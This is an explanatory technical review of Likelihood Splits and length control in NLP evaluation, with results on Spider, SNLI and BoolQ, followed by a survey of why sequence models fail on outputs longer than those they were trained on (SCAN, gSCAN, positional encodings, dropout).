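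Regression also uses all the data, and it can estimate what would happen at equal length even if few examples have equal lengths. The estimate then depends on the formula. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one for cases where a judge compares answers from two models:

log-odds of preferring model A = difference in ability + φ · tanh(d / s) + effect of the instruction

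Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. Leaving out the length term gives the preference at equal length. Because tanh levels off, reaching 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, the formula assumes that extra length soon stops mattering.

Adjusting for a confound can increase error if the adjustment assumes the wrong shape for the confound's relationship with the outcome. In *So Many Choices*, Keele and Grieve (2025) simulated data in which a treatment had a true effect of 1 and the outcome also depended on the square of a confound. A regression that adjusted for the confound linearly had a somewhat larger average error than one that ignored it. A linear adjustment for length could be just as wrong if a model's accuracy stays level up to the longest training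 example and then collapses.

It helps to check one method of length control against another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests whether reward models prefer stereotyped sentences to unrelated ones. The stereotyped sentences averaged 14.7 words and the unrelated ones 6.6. Adjusting for length by regression changed the scores by at most 0.11. A separate test with unrelated sentences of matched length gave slightly stronger preferences in the same direction for every model.

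The same work includes a test, WinoGender, in which no adjustment for length is possible. Its sentences differ only in a pronoun, and changing the pronoun always changes the length by the same amount, so any effect of length cannot be separated from the effect of the pronoun. Stuart gives a parallel from medicine. If all adolescents who use drugs heavily also drink heavily, no one can tell from the data which of the two caused the harm.

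## How much difficulty remained once length was controlled?

For the best model on Spider, controlling for length removed about 40% or 70% of the extra difficulty of a Likelihood Split, depending on how GPT-2 had scored the questions. On SNLI and BoolQ it removed none, and SNLI became slightly harder. Godbole and Jia obtained these results by fine-tuning pretrained models from 2019 and 2020 (T5, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) separately on each split. Current models are far stronger, so the differences between splits matter more here than the scores.

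### Spider

The table gives the exact-match accuracy of T5-base, a text-to-text model from Google. The questions were scored with GPT-2, either trained on other Spider questions ("fine-tuned") or left unchanged ("prompted").

| Split | Accuracy | Drop from the random split |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 78.6% | |
| Length split | 50.0% | 28.6 points |
| Likelihood Split, fine-tuned | 66.0% | 12.6 points |
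| Likelihood Split, fine-tuned, length-controlled | 71.3% | 7.3 points |
| Likelihood Split, prompted | 60.6% | 18.0 points |
| Likelihood Split, prompted, length-controlled | 73.5% | 5.1 points |

The length split was the hardest by a wide margin. Controlling for length reduced the drop on the fine-tuned Likelihood Split from 12.6 points to 7.3, leaving 58% of the original drop. On the prompted Likelihood Split, it reduced the drop from 18.0 points to 5.1, leaving 28%.

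The shares differ because the prompted ranking, made without fine-tuning, depends more on length. It therefore puts more of the longest questions, which T5-base handles badly, in the test set. Controlling for length removes 12.9 points of the drop on this split, compared with 5.3 on the other, and leaves the two splits about equally hard. The 28% figure is low mostly because the original drop was so large, so it doesn't show that the prompted scorer picks questions with little unusual about them besides length.

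Some of these differences could be luck. Each test set has 1,034 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of questions alone. The remaining drops of 7.3 and 5.1 points are 3.8 and 2.7 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be luck. The 2.2-point difference between the two length-controlled splits could easily be luck. Retraining the same model would add further variation, which Godbole and Jia do not report for Spider.

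They also tested a smaller T5 and two sizes of GPT-2, and repeated the scoring with GPT-2 large in place of GPT-2 medium. Across these eight combinations of model and scorer, 53% to 78% of the drop remained after length control on the fine-tuned splits, and 26% to 44% on the prompted ones. The length-controlled split was harder with the fine-tuned scorer every time, by 1.0 to 4.6 points. The combinations share many test questions, so this is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments, but the difference is probably real. One possible reason is that a scorer trained on Spider picks questions unusual for Spider, while an unchanged GPT-2 picks questions unusual for English text in general. A model trained on the rest of Spider would have seen fewer questions similar to the first kind.

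Replacing GPT-2 medium with GPT-2 large as the scorer changed 16% of the evaluation questions on the fine-tuned split and 10% on the prompted split. Without length control, T5-base's score fell another 4.2 points to 61.8% on the fine-tuned split and rose 2.4 points to 63.0% on the prompted split. With length controlled, its scores changed by no more than 1.6 points, to 69.7% and 72.0%. The share of the difficulty that remained after length control went from 58% to 53% on the fine-tuned split and from 28% to 42% on the prompted split. Fine-tuning the scorer on five folds of the data instead of three gave scores of 64.8% without length control and 69.2% with it, so 68% of the difficulty remained. The original figures of 58% and 28% are therefore rough.

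GPT-2 medium was also evaluated on the splits it had helped create. A test made from sentences to which one model assigns low likelihood might be unfairly hard for that model, a known problem with adversarial filtering, which removes the examples a particular model gets right. That did not happen to any great extent here, since GPT-2 medium scored 9.3 points below T5-base on the random split and between 8.8 and 11.4 points below it on the four Likelihood Splits.

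### SNLI and BoolQ

Godbole and Jia made three random splits each of SNLI and BoolQ. In the table, the figure after ± is the standard deviation of accuracy across each dataset's three splits. Both Likelihood Splits use the fine-tuned scorer.

| Dataset and model | Random splits | Likelihood Split | Length-controlled | Change from length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, RoBERTa-base | 89.6 ± 0.4 | 79.3 | 77.1 | −2.2 |
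| SNLI, RoBERTa-large | 90.5 ± 0.5 | 82.4 | 79.2 | −3.2 |
| SNLI, ELECTRA-base | 90.5 ± 0.2 | 80.1 | 78.4 | −1.7 |
| SNLI, ELECTRA-large | 91.0 ± 1.3 | 82.6 | 81.6 | −1.0 |
| BoolQ, RoBERTa-base | 74.9 ± 0.4 | 71.6 | 71.2 | −0.4 |
| BoolQ, RoBERTa-large | 84.4 ± 0.6 | 79.3 | 78.9 | −0.4 |
| BoolQ, ELECTRA-base | 78.8 ± 1.1 | 74.1 | 74.3 | +0.2 |
| BoolQ, ELECTRA-large | 85.5 ± 0.6 | 82.6 | 82.1 | −0.5 |

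On SNLI, all four models did worse with length controlled. ELECTRA-large, the most accurate, dropped by 1.0 point, which is less than the 1.3-point spread across its random splits, so this drop alone would mean little. For the other three models, the drop was more than five times the spread. With five folds, controlling for length lowered ELECTRA-large's score by 3.4 points and the others' by 2.5 to 3.4.

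On BoolQ, no model's accuracy changed by more than the spread. Accuracy fell for every model except ELECTRA-base, whose accuracy rose by 0.2 points. That rise is far too small to matter with 2,540 test questions, and with five folds the model's accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The safest reading is that length control made no measurable difference to BoolQ, or made it very slightly harder.

Controlling for length can make a test harder even though its examples get shorter. An evaluation set has a fixed size, and an uncontrolled split fills some of it with sentences that are long but otherwise ordinary. These are easy examples if length alone doesn't make a sentence harder for the model. Length control replaces them with shorter sentences that scored low for some other reason, such as an odd word. In Spider, though, the long questions were themselves hard, so removing them made the test easier.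 In SNLI and BoolQ, by contrast, a longer sentence does not require a longer answer.

Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, report an extreme case in which a length difference did not lower accuracy. They split SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with an algorithm that makes the training and test sets as dissimilar as it can. The training sentences averaged 7.2 words and the test sentences 15.3. A classifier could distinguish the two sets almost perfectly, but sentiment accuracy was the same as on a random split because the sentiment model was about equally accurate on short and long sentences.

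Length control affects the datasets differently, which also changes the headline results. Godbole and Jia's published summary gives the increase in error rate over a random split as 59% for Spider, 93% for SNLI and 33% for BoolQ, all from splits that weren't controlled for length. For the same models on the length-controlled splits, the same calculation gives 34%, 104% and 35%.

### What made the remaining examples hard

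Rare words are the clearest candidate for explaining the difficulty that remained. Godbole and Jia count a word as rare if it occurs at most once per million words in a large collection of American subtitles, which gives 561 rare words in Spider and 13,478 in SNLI. They then measure the fraction of rare words in each development set. A raw count would partly reflect length, because longer questions contain more rare words simply by having more words.

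On Spider, the Likelihood Splits had a higher fraction of rare words than 500 random splits, especially with the prompted scorer. Controlling for length raised the fraction further on both datasets, as expected, because a short sentence can have a very low total likelihood only if some of its words are very improbable. But rare words cannot fully explain the difficulty on Spider. T5-base did slightly better on the prompted scorer's length-controlled split than on the fine-tuned scorer's, even though the prompted scorer selected more rare words.

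The queries a model had to write for Spider were also harder. GPT-2 never received the queries, but unusual questions tended to require complex queries, and controlling for length reduced this tendency but did not remove it.

New combinations of query parts may have added to the difficulty. A compound is a structure built from several atoms, such as one query nested inside another. Compound divergence measures how much the distribution of compounds differs between training and evaluation queries, from 0 when the distributions are the same to 1 when they have no compounds in common. The table compares splits of Spider, including two that earlier researchers designed to test compositional generalisation. A template split keeps whole query patterns out of training, and a TMCD split makes compound divergence as large as possible.

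| Split | Compound divergence | T5-base accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 78.6% |
| Length | 0.092 | 50.0% |
| Template | 0.089 | 60.1% |
| TMCD | 0.322 | 66.2% |
| Likelihood Split, fine-tuned | 0.054 | 66.0% |
| Likelihood Split, fine-tuned, length-controlled | 0.049 | 71.3% |
| Likelihood Split, prompted | 0.056 | 60.6% |
| Likelihood Split, prompted, length-controlled | 0.052 | 73.5% |

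The TMCD split and the fine-tuned Likelihood Split were equally hard for T5-base, although compound divergence was six times higher in the TMCD split. With length controlled, the Likelihood Split's divergence was barely above that of a random split, so its difficulty must come largely from something other than compound divergence. New compounds could still be a cause, because the divergence measure can miss them. On the prompted split without length control, divergence was only 0.010 above random, but 43.6% of the development questions needed at least one compound that never occurred in training, compared with 25.5% on the random split.

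Godbole and Jia measure grammatical complexity with the Yngve score, which comes from a diagram of a sentence's grammar and roughly measures how many unfinished phrases a reader has to keep in mind at once. In Spider, the evaluation questions had higher scores than the training questions, but controlling for length narrowed the difference. In SNLI, controlling for length reversed the difference for the second sentence of each pair, so the evaluation sentences became simpler than the training ones. The models still did worse on the evaluation sentences, so complex grammar cannot explain why the length-controlled SNLI split is hard.

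The Flesch-Kincaid grade, a standard measure of reading difficulty, did not reverse in the same way and remained somewhat higher for the SNLI evaluation sentences after length control. The grade depends only on words per sentence and syllables per word. When sentence length matches, the remaining difference must come from words with more syllables, which fits the finding about rare words.

Godbole and Jia also read through examples that RoBERTa-large got wrong on the length-controlled SNLI split. Several required knowledge of the world. In one pair, the first sentence describes a performer jumping off the stage into a crowd of fans, and the second is "The artist is crowdsurfing." The second sentence follows from the first, but the model answered that it neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. Another pair requires knowing that Lincoln Logs are a construction toy.

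Other errors had less to do with the model. In one pair, somebody had evidently typed "crown" instead of "crowd", so the sentence no longer followed from the scene, although it was still officially labelled as following. In a few other pairs, the correct label was debatable. Typing mistakes make sentences improbable, so any method that collects improbable sentences will also collect some mistakes.

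Human accuracy gives some idea of how much of the difficulty comes from bad examples. About a tenth of SNLI examples have labels from five people each, and Godbole and Jia used those labels to estimate human accuracy on every split.

| Split of SNLI | People | ELECTRA-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 90.5% |
| Likelihood Split, fine-tuned | 83.6% | 82.6% | 82.4% |
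| Likelihood Split, fine-tuned, length-controlled | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.2% |
| Likelihood Split, prompted | 85.2% | 85.9% | 85.0% |
| Likelihood Split, prompted, length-controlled | 86.4% | 84.9% | 84.3% |

People lost 5.1 points on the fine-tuned split, so a fair part of the models' drop of about 8 points probably reflects ambiguous or wrongly labelled examples. Length control then raised human accuracy slightly and lowered that of both models. ELECTRA-large scored 2.3 points above people on random data but 2.8 points below them on the fine-tuned split with length controlled. The examples that replaced the long ones were apparently harder for models in particular. The human sample was small, and a difference of 0.8 points could be chance, but the prompted splits changed in the same direction. Adversarial filtering seems to collect many more doubtful examples, since human accuracy on SNLI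 fell from 88% to 78% in its hardest version.

SNLI's annotators wrote in ways that partly reveal the label, which models can use as a shortcut. A RoBERTa-large model given only the second sentence got 70.2% right on random splits, where guessing would give about 33%. It got 64.6% on the fine-tuned Likelihood Split, with or without length control, so the shortcut was less useful there. On the prompted split, length control raised its accuracy from 67.2% to 69.6%, close to the figure for random splits.

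### How much do harder queries explain?

Godbole and Jia used Spider's difficulty ratings to estimate how much of the drop comes from a harder mix of queries. They compared the development sets of the random split and the uncontrolled prompted split.

| Query difficulty | Share, random | Share, prompted | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 22.5% | 7.7% | 92.3% | 81.3% |
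| Medium | 40.9% | 43.5% | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Hard | 20.1% | 23.3% | 78.4% | 60.1% |
| Extra hard | 16.4% | 25.4% | 62.9% | 52.5% |
| All | | | 80.6% | 64.8% |

Weighting T5-base's accuracies on the random split by the shares in the prompted split gives the projected total:

0.077 × 92.3 + 0.435 × 82.3 + 0.233 × 78.4 + 0.254 × 62.9 = 77.15

Giving the random split the prompted split's harder mix of queries would lower its accuracy from 80.6% to 77.15%, about 3.5 of the 15.8 points separating the two splits. Giving the prompted split the random split's easier mix would raise its accuracy from 64.8% to 68.3%, also 3.5 points. By either method, the mix of difficulty accounts for a little over a fifth of the drop.

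Godbole and Jia repeated the calculation for new compounds. On the random split, T5-base answered 61.4% of the questions that needed a new compound and 87.1% of the others. Weighting these figures by each group's share of the prompted split predicts an accuracy of 75.9%, which explains 4.7 points of the drop. Complex queries are more likely to contain new compounds, so the two explanations probably overlap. Even if they did not, together they would explain only about half of the drop.

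This split did not control for length, so the other half may not be due to unusual wording. On the test sets, controlling for length recovered 12.9 of the 18.0 points that T5-base had lost on the prompted split. Length could therefore explain much of what the ratings and the compounds do not, including the lower accuracy within each level of difficulty. Repeating the calculation on a length-controlled split would help isolate the other causes.

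### Reversed splits

Any split that makes the training and test sets differ might lower accuracy, regardless of which examples are in each. To check this, Godbole and Jia trained models on the less likely examples and tested them on the most likely ones.

| Dataset and model | Random | Likelihood Split | Reversed | Length-controlled | Length-controlled, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, T5-base | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.9% | 71.3% | 81.5% |
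| SNLI, ELECTRA-large | 91.0% | 82.6% | 96.7% | 81.6% | 97.4% |
| BoolQ, ELECTRA-large | 85.5% | 82.6% | 85.8% | 82.1% | 86.8% |

The reversed splits were easier than the random ones for all three models, so a mismatch between training and test data is not enough to cause a drop, and the direction of the mismatch also matters. On Spider, length control brought both directions closer to the random split, raising the original split's score by 5.3 points and lowering the reversed split's by 2.4. This fits the idea that long questions made the original test harder and short ones made the reversed test easier. With lengths matched, the two directions still differed by about 10 points.

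The reversed splits do not show whether unlikely examples are hard because the model trained on few others like them, or would be hard whatever it had trained on. Accuracy on a test set of common examples would be high in either case.

### Why the surviving share is only approximate

On the fine-tuned Spider split, 58% of the drop remained after controlling for length. This does not show that length caused the other 42%, or that other factors caused the 58%, because controlling for length also changes the training set and brings different questions into the test.

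A long question removed from the test set usually moves into training, where it may make the model better at long questions. An unusual short question from the training set replaces it. This question may be harder than average, and the model can no longer learn from it. The measured change in accuracy is the net result of these effects.

Suppose that length lowered T5-base's accuracy by 8 points on the uncontrolled split, and that the unusual short questions that replaced the long ones lowered it by 3 points. Length control would then raise accuracy by only 5 points, and a reader would underestimate the effect of length. On SNLI, length doesn't seem to lower accuracy, so only the effect of the replacements remains, which would explain why accuracy fell. Some of the 58% that remained on Spider may also come from longer SQL queries, whose length the split does not control.

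A researcher could separate these effects by testing both models on the same questions, as long as neither had trained on them. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) ran a related check in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*. They grouped social media posts by a fine-tuned model's internal representations and put whole groups in the test set, so that a model had to recognise hate speech unlike any in its training set. On the HateXplain dataset, the hardest split lowered the F1 score from around 65 to the level of random guessing or below.

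The models' failure on the hard split was specific to the kinds of post missing from its training set. Züfle and colleagues had set aside a random tenth of the data before splitting it, and on those posts, models trained on the hard split did about as well as models trained on random data. The hard split's training set was therefore good enough for ordinary posts. Length did not explain the failure. The correlation between the drop in F1 and the length of the test posts was 0.12 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other, and neither was statistically significant.

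Godbole and Jia do not report a test of this kind. It would be most useful for the uncontrolled Spider splits, where a model trained mainly on short questions might do worse on long ones in general, even those with ordinary wording.

### Later uses of the method

Later researchers have adopted the idea of ranking examples by likelihood more often than they have used the splits themselves. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) adopts Godbole and Jia's definition of rare examples but applies it only to statements of similar length and format. It fills the same sentence pattern with common or rare names. One common statement is that an organisation with a branch in the Great Lakes Region has an office in North America. The rare version uses the Tarapacá Region and South America instead.

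The resulting dataset has 54,000 statements of each kind. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, did 21% worse in relative terms on the rare statements, while people did about equally well on both. Sentence length can hardly explain GPT-4's drop, though rare names often take more tokens than common ones. Because only the names change, the test measures knowledge of obscure things more than understanding of unusual wording.

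*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a study of how probability affects what language models can do, controls length more strictly. It starts with 100 news sentences and creates a second set by using a model to replace some words with less probable ones that have the same number of letters and tokens. A third set keeps the words of the second but shuffles all except the first and last, which lowers the probability further. This control is possible because the study creates new sentences, whereas a Likelihood Split has to use those already in a dataset.

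Work on database queries has mostly used other splits. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025), for example, splits the Russian version of Spider by query pattern and by query length to test whether confidence estimates can detect models' likely errors.

Likelihood Splits are now easy to apply because Larson and Shah include them in a free software library with 31 ways of splitting a dataset, and length control is an option. Their experiments do not cover Likelihood Splits, so they have no results for newer models to compare with those on Spider, SNLI and BoolQ. They warn that with so many methods to choose from, it is easy to pick a split that makes a model look bad, and they recommend always reporting the score on a random split as well.

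## Why do models fail on sequences longer than those they were trained on?

The length split was the hardest of the Spider splits and lowered T5-base's score by 28.6 points. The reason is hard to isolate on Spider, because its long questions also tend to need complicated queries. Most of the detailed evidence comes from SCAN, where a small grammar generates every command and researchers can choose exactly what a model trains on.

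### The SCAN and gSCAN length splits

Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network on the commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on the rest, which need 24 to 48. The best design averaged 20.8% accuracy on this length split, compared with 99.8% for the best design on a random split. The design that did best across all their experiments scored 13.8% on the length split. Almost all its correct answers were for the shortest test sequences, and its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions.

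Length may not be the reason for that drop. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* that a phrase like "jump around left thrice" needs 24 actions by itself, so no such phrase occurs in training, whatever the verb or direction. About 80% of the test commands contain one. A count from SCAN's grammar shows that these phrases appear in only 8 of the 336 test commands with 24 actions, 192 of the 448 with 25, and all of those with 26 or 27. A network that could not handle the new phrase would therefore fail abruptly at 26 actions, even if length made no difference to it.

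Lake and Baroni also tested whether their networks simply stopped too early. Whenever a network's first choice was to end the output before it reached the correct length, they used its second choice. The best network's score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. About 80% of the test commands contain the missing phrase, so this network must have got at least half of those right to score 60.2%. The design that performed best overall improved much less, from 13.8% to 23.6%. Even with the correct length supplied, the best network's accuracy fell from 96% on commands with 24 actions to 23% on those with 48.

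gSCAN, a later benchmark, has a length split without missing phrases. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) describe it in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. Each command refers to objects on a grid, so the same words can require few or many actions depending on where the target is. An agent told to walk "while spinning", for instance, turns four times before each step. A target three squares straight ahead then takes 15 actions, and one four squares ahead takes 20.

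Ruis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on examples with up to 15 actions and tested it on examples with up to 47. The training examples covered every possible instruction, but the network got only 2.10% of the test exactly right, compared with 97.69% on a random split. A model can therefore fail on longer sequences even when they contain no new phrases. The test still includes unfamiliar situations, though, because targets that take more actions to reach also tend to be further away.

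In 2026, SCAN's length split was still hard for language models fine-tuned on the task. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) used two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the correct output token by token. In reinforcement learning, it writes several complete answers to each command and learns from each answer's score.

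| Training method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.88% | 18.41% |
| Reinforcement learning, credit for exact answers only | 18.49% | 22.68% |
| Reinforcement learning, partial credit | 23.44% | 21.81% |

Accuracy was highest on outputs of 24 to 26 actions, where reinforcement learning also helped most, and generally declined on longer ones. The missing phrase complicates this result too, because by the same count from the grammar, 45% of commands that produce 24 to 26 actions do not contain it, compared with only 7% of commands that produce more.

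Many of the wrong answers were close. The Llama model with partial credit got only 23% of its answers entirely right, but its pattern of actions matched the correct one at 92% of positions. An answer that stopped two actions short of the required 26 would also match at 92% of positions and still score zero, so early stopping could explain some of these near misses.

Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce, while adding few new ones. With ten attempts at each command, the supervised Llama model produced a correct answer for 23.8% of commands, and the one trained with partial credit did so for 24.4%.

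These scores come from two small models trained on short examples, so they don't show the limits of the strongest current models. Newman and colleagues mention a 2020 system that scored 100% by searching for SCAN's grammar instead of generating the actions one at a time. There are theoretical limits on what a transformer can learn from short inputs, but researchers have traced much of the failure on SCAN to more ordinary causes by changing one part of a model or its training at a time.

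### Learning when to stop

A model ends its output by producing an end-of-sequence token. If no training output has more than 22 actions, a rule such as "always stop by the 22nd action" fits the training data as well as "stop when the command is complete", but only the second rule works on commands that require more than 22 actions.

Newman and colleagues asked whether learning to stop also affects what a model writes before it stops. They trained one version of each model with an end-of-sequence token after every training output and another without it. At test time they supplied the correct length to both, so the outputs could differ only in content.

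The simplest task used strings of round and square brackets, in which a model must close each bracket with the right kind. It compared two versions of an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, only one of which was trained to stop. For strings nested up to four deep, the training examples had 88 to 116 brackets and the test examples had 950 to 1,050. Both versions were perfect at the training lengths. On the long strings, the version trained to stop favoured the right closing bracket by a wide margin 60% of the time, compared with 86% for the other version. With nesting up to six deep, the figures were 68% and 98%.

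The networks' internal states suggest why. In both versions, the states formed clusters, one for each set of brackets still open. In the version trained with an end-of-sequence token, the states also moved steadily across each cluster as the string went on, so they encoded position as well as open brackets. On strings longer than those in training, the states reached the edges of the clusters or left them, and the predictions got worse. Training without the token required the network to track position much less.

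On SCAN, Newman and colleagues also moved the cutoff between training and test lengths, so that the missing phrase occurred in training. The table gives the median exact-match accuracy over five runs for five of their cutoffs.

| Longest training output (actions) | 22 | 26 | 28 | 33 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, stops by itself | 16% | 61% | 64% | 45% | 85% |
| LSTM, trained to stop, correct length supplied | 18% | 71% | 77% | 74% | 95% |
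| LSTM, never trained to stop, correct length supplied | 61% | 83% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Transformer, stops by itself | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer, trained to stop, correct length supplied | 53% | 76% | 57% | 77% | 97% |
| Transformer, never trained to stop, correct length supplied | 58% | 82% | 85% | 100% | 100% |

At the original cutoff of 22, supplying the correct length barely helped the LSTM that had learned to stop, because learning to stop had also damaged the content of its output. Once the end-of-sequence token became the most likely choice, the network's internal state tended to stay in one place. When Newman and colleagues blocked that token, the network often repeated its last action or produced unrelated ones.

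The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, shows a different pattern. At a cutoff of 22, supplying the length raised its accuracy from 0% to 53%, and leaving the end-of-sequence token out of training added only 5 points, so most of the measured loss in accuracy came from deciding when to stop. At a cutoff of 40, the transformer could write 97% of the long sequences correctly but never ended one in the right place.

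The effect of training without the token was much weaker on real language. Newman and colleagues trained models to translate German into English, using only translations up to a certain length. They scored longer translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. With a training limit of 10 tokens, a transformer scored 1.27 when it stopped by itself and 4.87 when the researchers chose the best stopping point. The version never trained to stop scored 4.65. Its score on translations of familiar length was about 27, so early stopping explains only a small part of the failure. Newman and colleagues suspect that both versions learned other cues to length from ordinary sentences.

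A model that never learned to stop isn't useful by itself. But in the bracket task, a simple classifier using the network's internal state identified, with 92% to 100% accuracy, where a long string was allowed to end. It may therefore be possible to learn the content first and the stopping rule separately.

### Positions the model has never used

A transformer processes the tokens of a text together, so it needs an extra signal for their order. With absolute positions, it adds one set of numbers to the first token, another to the second, and so on. If no training sequence has more than 22 tokens, the numbers for position 23 are never used in training. A formula can supply numbers for any position, but the rest of the network has not been trained to use those beyond position 22.

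With relative positions, the model uses the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. The previous token is always one step back, whether the current token is the 10th or the 40th. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) compared the two methods on SCAN while keeping the other training settings the same. It also tested a transformer that uses the same weights in every layer. All the models had to predict when to end their output.

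| Longest training output (actions) | 22 | 26 | 28 | 33 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, absolute positions | 0% | 29% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 20% | 61% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shared layers, absolute positions | 2% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shared layers, relative positions | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Transformers often fail to stop at the right point in longer sequences largely because of how they represent position. A model that identifies the end of a sequence by its absolute position will misplace the end when the sequence is longer. Transformers that used relative positions learned a stopping rule that worked at nearly twice the training length.

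At the original cutoff of 22, relative positions raised accuracy only to 20%, almost exactly the share of test commands that avoid the missing phrase, so Csordás and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to new combinations. That probably explains most of them, but Newman and colleagues' transformers scored 53% and 58% at this cutoff when given the length. Stopping in the right place may therefore still be part of the difficulty when the phrase is new.

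Relative positions helped less elsewhere. On a split of CFQ by output length, they raised accuracy from 57% to 64% in an ordinary transformer and from 77% to 81% in one with shared layers. Sharing the layers helped more. On COGS, whose logical forms number the words by position, relative positions raised an ordinary transformer's accuracy only from 80% to 81%.

### Overfitting to the training lengths

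If untrained positions were the only problem, a model trained on long sequences should handle short ones, since it has trained on all their positions. *Sequence Length is a Domain* tests this by training Transformers to make simple edits to strings built from two symbols. Each type of edit had its own model, trained on 28,000 strings of 11 to 15 symbols.

| Edit | 0–10 symbols | 11–15 symbols | 16–20 symbols |
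|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the string | 62.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a symbol at the end | 59.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a symbol at the start | 41.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the first symbol | 52.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the last symbol | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Reverse the string | 0% | 84.4% | 0% |

The models failed completely on longer strings and did badly on shorter ones too. They even miscopied more than a third of short strings, though copying requires no calculation. They had evidently learned both how to edit a string and to write outputs of roughly the training length.

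The English-to-Czech translation models showed the same pattern. Each did best on test sentences whose correct translations were about as long as those it had trained on. On other sentences, output length depended more on the training data than on the sentence being translated, so translations were too short from models trained on short sentences and too long from models trained on long ones. The model trained on translations of 71 to 80 tokens produced output up to ten times too long when the correct translation had 10 tokens or fewer. These length errors were the main reason for the lower scores. The models for the longest ranges also had the least training data, which probably lowered their scores further.

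Another experiment separated output length from the difficulty of long sentences. The researchers joined short sentence pairs end to end until each training example had 51 to 60 tokens of Czech. These examples contain no long sentences, so a model cannot learn from them how distant parts of one sentence relate. Models trained on joined sentences of 11 to 20 or 21 to 30 tokens still translated real long sentences about as well as a model trained on real sentences of 51 to 60 tokens. A model trained on joined sentences of at most 10 tokens fell behind on test sentences of more than about 40 tokens. Much of the apparent difficulty of long sentences therefore came from too little training on long outputs, though joining very short sentences did not fully substitute for training on long ones.

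The same overfitting may add to the difficulty of an uncontrolled Likelihood Split, which leaves fewer long examples to train on.

### More training can make it worse

A model that overfits to length should get worse at other lengths as training continues. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) report this decline in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*. They trained transformers with 400 million parameters on 40 billion tokens of text, in pieces of about 2,000 tokens. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens with RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding particular facts in a long document.

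With weight decay, which pulls a model's weights slightly towards zero at every step, performance on long texts peaked after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps with a RULER score 55% higher, then fell to almost half of that peak by the end of training. It is surprising that weight decay made the decline start earlier, because it is a standard remedy for overfitting.

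Dropout, another standard remedy, did help. It sets a random share of the values inside a network to zero during training, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. At 44,000 steps, a model trained with a new form of dropout scored 60% higher on RULER than the one with neither dropout nor weight decay, and its performance on long texts declined much less afterwards.

The position of the dropout step turned out to be important. Most transformer code applies dropout before normalisation, which divides a set of values by their typical size. To make up for the values it removes, dropout enlarges the ones it keeps. The typical size therefore rises during training, and normalisation divides by too much. If p is the share of values that dropout removes and κ is the share of the signal's mean square that comes from the part subject to dropout, the average input to the next layer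 shrinks in training by a factor of about

1 / √(1 + κp / (1 − p))

With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the factor is 0.91. In normal use dropout is off, so the next layer gets inputs about 10% larger on average than those it trained on. Vasylenko and colleagues avoid this by applying dropout after normalisation. Their new form, VPAD, also corrects the spread of the values.

They then tried these methods on SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, starting from a checkpoint trained only on texts of up to 4,000 tokens. They trained it on another billion tokens at that length. "Needle" is the score for finding one fact hidden in a long text. All the dropout rows use p = 0.3.

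| Further training | Needle, 8,000 tokens | Needle, 256,000 tokens | RULER, 4,000 tokens | RULER, 8,000 tokens | RULER, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Without weight decay | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

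The model without dropout fell from a perfect needle score to zero when the text length doubled. Untrained positions cannot be the only cause, because before the extra training, Vasylenko and colleagues had limited the layers that use position information to looking back at most 4,000 tokens, a distance already covered in training. The remaining layers use no position information.

Removing weight decay made no difference in this experiment, so the evidence against it comes from models trained from scratch. The dropout method, VPAD, lowered the RULER score by 5.7 points at the original length of 4,000 tokens, and its score of 27.4 at 32,000 tokens is still poor. VPAD also helped Mamba2, which is a recurrent model rather than a transformer, roughly doubling accuracy on a copying task from 33.1% with weight decay to 68.9%.

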